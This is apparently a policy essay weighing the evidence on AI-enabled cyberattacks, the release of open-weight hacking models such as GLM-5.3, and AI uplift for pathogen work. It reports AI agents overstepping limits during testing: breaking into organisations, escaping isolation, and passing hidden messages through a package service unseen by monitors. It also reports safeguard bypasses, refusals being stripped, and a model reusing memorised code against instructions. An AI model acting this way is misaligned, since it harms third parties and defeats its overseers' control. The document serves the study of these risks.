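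This was far milder than the attack on Hugging Face, but it involved Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were either unreleased or running with reduced safeguards. The Next Web (2026) reports that Yaron Singer, who runs Frontier Security, blamed missing guardrails in the public version of Kimi K3. Missing guardrails can't fully explain such behaviour, since Opus 4.7 had been through safety training and did something much worse.

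Evidence that criminals use open-weight models is mostly indirect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites research that identified versions of open-weight models with extra training for malicious tasks, and adds that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's refusals. This evidence shows that criminals have the means and the interest, but not what they have done with the models.

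Reports of actual attacks tend to leave out details about the models used. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used "open-source AI agents" in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. But open-source agent software can work with either a closed or an open-weight model, so the class of model is unclear. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) names DeepSeek and describes Chinese state-affiliated groups that have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do mundane tasks and write advanced malicious software. The timing alone doesn't prove that DeepSeek caused the increase, or show whether the groups ran it privately or through an online service.

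The table below covers attacks and escapes. It leaves out discoveries of software flaws, such as the wave in October 2026, because finding a flaw is not an attack.

| Date | Model | Class | Did a person direct the attack? | Attribution and evidence | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported August 2025 | Claude, through Claude Code | Closed | Yes | Anthropic, from its own records | Data theft and extortion at 17 organisations |
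| September 2025 | Claude, through Claude Code | Closed | Yes | Anthropic, from its own records | Espionage against about 30 targets |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | Closed | Yes | Anthropic, from its own records | Large data thefts from companies and governments |
| January to February 2026 | Reportedly Claude and DeepSeek | Closed and open-weight | Yes | Amazon, for the campaign; the attacker's exposed files, for the models | Over 600 firewalls compromised, passwords stolen |
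| From April 2026 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an unreleased Claude model | Closed | Only against simulated targets | Anthropic, from test transcripts | Break-ins at three organisations |
| July 2026 | An unreleased OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Only against test software | OpenAI and Hugging Face, from matching records | Break-in at Hugging Face, theft of credentials and private code |
| Reported August 2026 | Mythos 5 | Closed | No instruction to take the unauthorised actions | AISI, from its own test | Unauthorised actions on the live internet |
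| Reported August 2026 | Kimi K3 | Open-weight | No | Frontier Security, from its own test | None to third parties |
| Reported August 2026 | "Open-source AI agents" | Unclear | Yes | Dream | Attack on Taiwan's government |
| Reported August 2026 | DeepSeek | Open-weight, possibly through an online service | Yes | Researchers cited by Bloomberg | More than twice as many attacks by the groups involved |

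### Why closed models dominate the list

*Lessons from the hacks* (Lambert, 2026) says that closed models have arguably caused more harm so far than open ones. This is true of documented harm but may not be true of all harm, because the documentation comes largely from companies that can see only their own customers.

Nobody has a comparable view of how people use open-weight models. Casper and colleagues note that people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone, and that researchers struggle to track where such models go or how people use them.

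A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open-weight models on their own machines. Providers detect and publish 20% of the first kind. Investigators trace only 2% of the second kind, in cases where they happen to recover the attacker's computer. The public would hear of 20 attacks with closed models and two with open-weight models, and might conclude that closed models were ten times as dangerous. The observed ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the detection rates. Nobody knows the detection rates, so nobody can calculate the true ratio from the table.

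The same problem affects accidents. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching a huge number of transcripts after a rival's disclosure prompted it to look. Someone running Kimi K3 as an agent at home probably wouldn't do a similar search, and the experience of Anthropic's victims suggests that the target might not notice either. Lambert thinks AI companies have probably also had other incidents that they haven't found or haven't reported.

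The list is lopsided even within the closed class. Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, and it describes those in its September report as the most notable and novel rather than typical. Other companies may have similar cases that they have not described in as much detail. Closed models may also appear more often because more people use them. A fair comparison of how dangerous the two classes are would require data on how much each class is used, as well as the number of attacks.

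Provider records can also be misleading. An attacker who uses a stolen access key appears in them as the key's owner, and the activist who attacked European parties deliberately blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Buyers on the black market can't be sure which model they are using. Anthropic describes a criminal group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. An attacker who bought access from that group might sincerely but wrongly tell investigators that they had used Claude.

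### Evidence that could correct the bias

An attacker's computer is often the best source of evidence that doesn't depend on the AI provider. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a server that an attacker had left exposed and found settings for four AI tools. One used DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own online service. Two used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus through intermediaries. The fourth could use several Chinese models, including GLM-5 and Kimi, through another online service.

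This attacker had set up both closed and open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of models such as GLM-5, but the attacker accessed them over the internet, through companies that could have kept records. Investigators therefore need to establish both whether a model was open-weight and whether it ran on its developer's servers, another company's, or a machine the attacker controlled. Only in the last case would there be no provider with records to check.

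Settings like these show which tools an attacker prepared, but not what each one did. Unit 42 recovered no chat logs from Codex, the tool that used GPT-5.4. Given the case of the fake Claude reseller, a model's name in a settings file is also only moderately good evidence of which model the attacker used, particularly when the attacker reached it through an intermediary.

If an attacker ran a model privately, investigators would need to find its weights, the software used to run it or saved conversations on a seized machine. Rental records could help with the largest models, because these need dozens of data-centre chips and few attackers own that many. But the records would show only that someone had rented enough chips to run such a model.

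Identifying an attacker's model from the traces left on a victim's systems is even harder. Casper and colleagues list model provenance and forensics among the field's unsolved technical problems. Progress on these would help people track how open-weight models spread and what they do. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat an attack's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it.

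The firms that companies hire to investigate break-ins could provide better statistics, because victims call them regardless of which model the attacker used. For each case, these firms could record the model, where it ran and how good the evidence was. They would need to include cases where they couldn't tell. If open-weight models appeared much more often in their figures than in the published cases, the difference would give a rough idea of how biased the published cases are. Some bias would remain, because investigators learn most from careless attackers, and careful ones may be the most likely to run a model privately.

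### What the test incidents mean for the two policies

The incidents in which models attacked real systems during tests matter for policy no matter how many others went unrecorded, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a model can break into a real company without anyone telling it to.

These incidents have almost no bearing on release restrictions, since none of them depended on anyone publishing weights. A frontier restriction, however, covers training and internal use, where the problems at OpenAI developed. During training in May, OpenAI's agents were leaving one another unauthorised messages and finding ways onto the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board, but advised that the run didn't need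 to be stopped. A rule requiring developers to resolve such warnings before they continue training or testing could have interrupted these events in late May or on 27 June.

OpenAI took steps of this kind afterwards. It stopped training and running the research model on 25 July, and it delayed other frontier training runs. It now accepts a need for "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep safeguards ahead of the risks.

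Still, the incidents are a stronger reason to put conditions on frontier work than to slow it down. Claude broke into its victims' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and a correctly configured test network would have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents. A slower schedule with the same faulty network would not have prevented them, and there might even have been more accidents if developers had spent the extra time on more tests of hacking ability.

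The Hugging Face breach is better evidence for slowing down. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they got out by exploiting flaws its staff did not know about. If models get better at exploiting such flaws faster than developers improve their defences, a slower pace would give the defences time to catch up.

Publishing the weights of a model with the same tendencies would matter because the developer couldn't recall them, as Moonshot AI can't recall Kimi K3. OpenAI could still restrict access to its research model. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and people with no security team could then run them as agents. In the Kimi K3 test, the closest documented example so far, the model only looked up an answer.

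## What happened after advanced hacking ability became downloadable?

In late August 2026 Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that can build working cyberattacks almost as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of that ability. Several commentators had warned that such a model would do great damage in the wrong hands, so the months since its release have been a rough test of their warnings. By early October nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Then a wave of critical software flaws came to light, and one of the leading critics of the warnings became less confident.

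### How Z.ai released it

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios reported that the company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai held the weights back for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and let only selected security partners use the model. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three layers of protection: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, which is the only layer that comes with a downloaded copy.

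The delay was still unusual. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in the same article, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights.

Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders. It said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once it released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art.

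After the two weeks, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The model has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so running a private copy takes far less hardware.

### What the tests found

In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 was well behind the best closed models at turning flaws into attacks. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen. But Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview, the model that caused the alarm in April, so GLM-5.3 could trail Mythos 5 and still have caught up with Mythos Preview.

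In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date and put it about four months behind the American frontier, according to Ariel Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a post on the hosting company Donweb's blog. Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so CAISI's estimate is consistent with the two models being comparable.

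Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview directly in the report that Fasano and colleagues published on 29 September. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each built around a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). That difference is small enough to be chance. On 100 random tasks from one of Anthropic's internal benchmarks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 in none.

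Anthropic also had an expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to stop it from cooperating with attackers. Anthropic's team tried three ways around them, which got the model to cooperate 64%, 92% and 100% of the time. The simulation didn't run any code, so these percentages don't measure whether the attacks would have worked. None of the three methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Within days of GLM-5.3's release, other developers published versions with the refusals removed.

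Anthropic sells closed models and had predicted that this ability would spread, so a check by someone with less at stake is useful. Japan's AI Safety Institute provided one on 30 October, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026) from the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The institute gave each model one try at each ExploitBench task and ran the submitted code to see what that code could do. It then sorted the results into five tiers and scored them from 0 to 16.

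| Model | Average score | Tasks in the top tier | Tasks in the top three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

Z.ai reported a score of about 8.70 for GLM-5.3 on this scale, and CAISI reported about 9.8, although CAISI counted the best of three tries. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost the Japanese testers an estimated $679, or about $17 per task.

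In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61, well below its predecessor. The logs showed that the model had never submitted anything for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and the score rose almost fourteenfold. A tester who had not checked the logs might have concluded that the model was nearly harmless. On 2 October, the institute had reported that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had based that judgement on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had already been available for a month.

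Building an exploit is only one part of an attack on an organisation. The security firm Irregular tested the rest with 13 scenarios, based on real incidents, in which a model has to choose a route into a simulated network, move between machines and recover from mistakes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. This was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Completing a scenario "at least once" is a generous standard, because a failed attempt on a real network can alert the defenders, and the attacker may not get a second try.

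Irregular also gave reasons to distrust some high scores. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code it had memorised during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, because the model could in effect compare the altered code with the original. It repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when the researchers explicitly forbade it. Success on familiar code may therefore not carry over to code a model has never seen. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so the result doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 is unusually overrated.

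The ExploitBench results have a similar weakness. The flaws were already public, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses of them or even working exploits. The Japanese institute adds that it tested attacks on V8 alone, whereas a real browser has further layers of protection around the engine.

### The Firefox study

Epoch AI's experiment on Firefox avoids both problems. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the researchers had GLM-5.3 attack the six versions of the browser released between 17 September and 26 October. The browser's protections were on, and the model had only the information that was public when each version came out. Z.ai had published the weights in August, so the model couldn't have memorised the fixes.

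The experiment took advantage of what security experts call the *patch gap*. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so the code that fixes a flaw can appear online before users receive the update. Until they do, an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and use it against them. This used to take a lot of time and expertise, or access to a restricted frontier model.

GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions. For each, it built a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page, without a further click. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own, stopped the work, although the team had described it to the model as a security exercise.

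Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing, but the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and the construction of a realistic offline environment. A criminal might manage without the environment but would probably need some of the trial and error, so a first attack would cost somewhere between the two figures. The total averages more than $16,000 for each of the six versions. That is too much for a bored teenager, but not for an organised criminal group that expects to steal more. Once the method works, attacking each further release costs far less.

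The team spent a similar amount on Google Chrome and failed. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since another attempt might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model. The stronger model they had in mind was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

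Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, points out that an exploit like this is only one stage of an attack. The attacker still has to get people to visit the page. That is a real obstacle, but criminals lured people to malicious websites long before AI. The study therefore suggests that GLM-5.3 makes a scarce and expensive part of an attack cheaper and leaves the other parts largely unchanged.

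### The warnings of April

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects several warnings from the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that if such capabilities spread, the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said that if the model reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that attackers would have unknown flaws to exploit in essentially all software, and that the result "would be chaos".

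On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, Lambert argued that these fears had been wrong. Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had by all measures crossed the threshold associated with Mythos, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model, Lambert claimed, the world would have been "more or less fine", because the existing rise in security incidents would have sped up but not jumped suddenly. Lambert argued that people who wanted to restrict open models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that the current ones would cripple digital infrastructure, and that they were on course to be wrong.

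Some of the warnings are easier to falsify than others. Wiblin's is fairly definite, but Anthropic's "could be severe" has no date or probability, so no number of quiet months would refute it. The analyst Martyna Chmura made a forecast that is easier to check, writing on 28 April in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) that attackers would probably make more use of known flaws that users had not yet patched over the following months. The Firefox study shows that an open-weight model can help with closely related attacks, but it does not show that criminals have used one in this way.

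In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe gives a different warning, about a weaker model. Saxe argues that cybercriminals generally aren't held back by any single task, such as finding new flaws, and that they would gain more from an assistant that helps with every stage of an attack and runs privately, where no company can see it. If Saxe is right, the harm would mostly be an increase in ordinary break-ins, which together could do a great deal of damage without the single spectacular event that Lambert's critics are waiting for.

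### Black October

Barely two weeks after Lambert's post, many critical software flaws became public, including PHP2Shell and one affecting GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code. By late October people were calling the month "Black October". On 29 October, news also broke of a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, and describes the number of known flaws as rising exponentially.

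In a follow-up the next day, Lambert still largely stood by the earlier post but was "nervous about it", and admitted that it should have said more precisely what "fine" meant. Lambert now expected a costly and turbulent change in how the industry builds and maintains software. People who already expected trouble from AI might call that fine, Lambert wrote, but the word undersold it for anyone else. Lambert also gave more credit to those who had soberly predicted a period of instability, and considered Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable than Wiblin's or Anthropic's. Lambert wrote that the chaos had so far reached the people who run large digital products but not the public.

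That revision concerns how bad things might get. Lambert's post doesn't connect PHP2Shell, the GitLab flaw or the Binance incident to GLM-5.3 or any other named model. Nor does it establish how people found the flaws, or whether AI had any part in the Binance incident. Even if AI found most of the October flaws, that would not show that open-weight models did harm, because defenders also use AI to look for flaws, often with the best closed models, and each flaw they report adds to the count. Disclosing a flaw is often the first step towards fixing it, though the Firefox study shows that disclosure can also give attackers a clue.

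The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a better measure of harm. Clubic's November 2026 article *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share is steady while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. That is broadly what Chmura forecast, and it fits Lambert's description of an acceleration. But the year's figures include eight months before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

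A run of technical failures in November looked at first like the predicted disaster. Microsoft's services went down, several banks' customers couldn't withdraw money, and a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. In *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, Thompson (2026) blames several causes, including a growing number of attackers using AI and companies rushing out software fixes that break other things. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, the Associated Press reported that month that the government and the companies had found no evidence that a cyberattack caused the outages or that they were linked.

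But rushing to fix flaws can also do damage. The director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to patches for flaws that AI had found. Microsoft's November update alone addressed 1,252 flaws, according to Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026). For each one, security teams had to weigh the risk of leaving it open against the risk that the fix would disrupt other software. Small teams with few resources maintain much of the software that the internet depends on, and a sudden flood of reports is especially hard for them to handle.

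There is still little evidence that attackers use open-weight models of any kind. The Japanese institute mentions a reported case in which attackers installed one in a hijacked cloud account, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. In such a case, the rental records would lead investigators to the victim. Dream reported the attack on Taiwan's government before GLM-5.3's weights were available, so that attack can't have involved a downloaded copy of the model.

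Lambert's statement that there was little public evidence of harm therefore holds up to 6 October. It doesn't show what caused the incidents after that date, which is still an open question.

### What a few months can show

Three months without a disaster is strong evidence against predictions of frequent disasters, but almost no evidence against predictions of rare ones. Suppose that releasing a model like GLM-5.3 leads to disasters at random, at an average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in the first three months is e^(−r/4). That chance would be about 0.25% if the rate were two disasters a month, 78% if it were one a year, and 98% if it were one a decade. Three months without a disaster therefore barely help distinguish a rate of one a year from one a decade, although the difference matters a great deal for policy.

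Real attackers also need time to learn what a new model can do, and victims need time to notice an attack. Anthropic took about three months to discover that its own models had broken into other organisations during tests, even though it had complete records. A criminal group that started using GLM-5.3 in September could still be inside its victims' networks, undetected, in December.

The lack of attacks traced to downloadable models is weaker evidence than the lack of visible disasters, because investigators can easily miss the use of a privately run model but would almost certainly notice a long failure of the power grid or the payment system, whatever the cause. So Lambert's case is most persuasive against the prediction that downloadable hacking ability would quickly cripple infrastructure. It is much less persuasive against Saxe's prediction that ordinary crimes would become more numerous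 and efficient, since that might only add to figures that were already rising.

The effect of GLM-5.3 will also get harder to isolate, because since November attackers have been able to use Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. An increase in attacks could be due to either model, to closed models, or to the growing number of published flaws.

Lambert's claim was about what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been downloadable from the start, but GLM-5.3 arrived more than four months later. By then, Fasano and colleagues report, selected defenders with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have found first, or how many the defenders had fixed by August. If defenders had fixed many flaws that attackers would otherwise have found first, the world may have coped with GLM-5.3 partly because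 Mythos Preview was not downloadable in April. In that case, the months since August can't show that releasing it in April would have been safe.

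## What does the evidence show about AI and pathogens?

Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to help from AI. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) treats the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack of any kind as still to come. In May 2026, the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel described many feared terrorist uses of AI as hypothetical. Small or failed plots are harder to rule out, because police and prosecutors don't always publish what a suspect asked a chatbot.

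Anthropic has published the closest thing to a public record of attempts to engineer pathogens with AI. It covers closed models used by trained scientists whose intentions are unclear. The largest experiments instead test whether models help beginners.

### The cases Anthropic published

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first company to publish such evidence. The people involved were all working scientists, and Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries.

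| Subject of the research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, including how easily it spreads | Later edited research documents | Blocked the original requests |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with data analysis and study design, mostly clerical work | Kept the researcher on two weak models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, using Opus 5 | Did not block it |
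| A catalogue of animal venoms, and software to generate improved versions | Helped build both | Largely let it through |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | Helped with several projects and their progress reports | Largely let it through |

The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* overstates these cases. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of the scientists meant harm, and it blocked only some of their work. The same experiments can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that it was "an incredibly nuanced situation".

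Some details are still worrying. The chikungunya work was planned for a military research institute, although the application presented it as civilian. The scientist redesigning toxins told Claude to describe them vaguely in reports to the funder. But when Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic treats the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models and evade its controls to get them, not that an attack is imminent.

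The chikungunya case also shows how little one company's refusals can achieve. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, and the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then set it up to use other models, with looser safeguards, for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developer had described the job as fixing excessive refusals. Anthropic doesn't identify the other models, so they may have been closed, open-weight or both.

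Anthropic deliberately allowed the toxin work. Its filter exists mainly to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and a filter can't distinguish an expert who is studying a new compound to make a painkiller from one who wants a poison. Anthropic concludes that companies should offer advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. Nobody can vet the users of a model that anyone can download. As with hacking, a company's records don't cover people who use private copies of an open-weight model.

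### How researchers measure uplift

*Uplift* is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, beyond what they could do with their other tools. If 30% of people can complete a task with a search engine and 40% can when they also have a model, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.33. A model can answer every question correctly and still provide no uplift if the answers were easy to find without it.

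In the cheapest tests, researchers ask the model questions without involving a user. They often give experts the same questions for comparison. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better in early 2025 than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. But an expert wrote the questions, and a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, or that anything has gone wrong.

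Experts can also question a model at length and judge its advice. In RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, researchers questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about recreating live poliovirus and judged the guidance accurate. RAND concludes that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The exercise shows that a downloadable model could give sound advice two years ago, but it had no comparison group and nobody tried to follow the advice in a laboratory.

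Randomised trials come closest to measuring uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, so any large difference in results is probably due to the model. In the trials of 2025 and 2026, the results were strikingly different depending on whether people worked at a computer or at a laboratory bench.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight sets of tests to 57 people with little experience of biology. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use leading closed models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems.

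Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and they rose from about 0.05 to 0.20. The margin of error on the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the effect is real and large on either measure.

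On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, novices scored 5.1% without a model and 27.7% with one. Experts with internet access but no AI scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more.

Models alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% without human help, while novices using models scored 25%, even though they had access to better answers than the ones they gave. In one set of long virology tasks, models didn't help at all. Everyone had received the scientific paper that explained the method, which may have left the models little to add.

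About 90% of the participants who had access to models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. The models were from the first half of 2025, before Anthropic's strictest biological filters, and the figure doesn't show how many participants had to get around a refusal.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of the physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Without being taught how, the participants attempted five tasks, which ranged from measuring liquids accurately to producing a harmless virus. Together,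 the tasks approximated the work of building a virus from its known genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without access (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that models reduce the chance of success, to 2.62.

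Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing), 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. People with models also got further through the tasks, and a higher share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers added the pooled estimate afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it fits the rest of the data.

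Forecasters had greatly overestimated both how many beginners would succeed and how much the models would help. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were that 12% of beginners would complete the core tasks without models and 27% would with them.

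### Why the results diverge

Laboratory work depends heavily on *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up by watching and practising. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what a healthy dish of cells looks like and how to handle it. The models also often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA assembly task, an error that a beginner can't easily spot. Participants with access to models placed their first orders for materials sooner, but those orders were no more likely to be correct.

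Skill at using the models may matter too. Participants who used them more did no better at cell culture, and 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Zhang and colleagues found that models often outperform the people using them, which also suggests that users don't get the full benefit of the models. This problem should shrink as people get used to AI and as models get better at prompting users for missing information, so the weak laboratory result may not last.

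The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Its participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But they weren't allowed to study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined person could take a year.

Smaller trials are inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight people found no evidence of uplift. Another, with ten people, favoured the group with AI but was too small to establish a difference. In Anthropic's tests where people only had to plan, uplift was 2.53-fold with Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with Sonnet 4. These results show the same gap between planning an experiment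 and doing one.

All of this evidence concerns beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university-level training in biology may gain more from models, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5 had devised changes that made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. This was a single, harmless procedure, but the result strongly suggests that models can help with practical biology.

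The scientists in Anthropic's cases are also much closer to trained users than to Hong and colleagues' undergraduates. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists one controlled trial with experts, in which 30 people got no significant uplift from Claude 3, a 2024 model. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that even Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can't give the same assurance about its current models.

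### Downloadable models in biology

Both large trials used closed models, but their results are also relevant to open-weight models. The 1.2-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's best closed model, mentioned earlier, comes from August 2025 tests of how well the open-weight model would resist tampering. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best open-weight and closed models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

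That leaves almost no lag on this test, compared with four to seven months in general ability and hacking. One set of questions can't establish that the lag in biology is always this short, since models may differ more on a long project than on individual answers. But it means that while Hong and colleagues' trial was still running, people could download models with roughly the abilities it was testing, and a restriction on frontier models introduced today could not withdraw them.

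The result also shows why marginal risk is awkward to apply. According to the same paper, OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, even though comparable models were already available. Both findings can be true if the addition was small.

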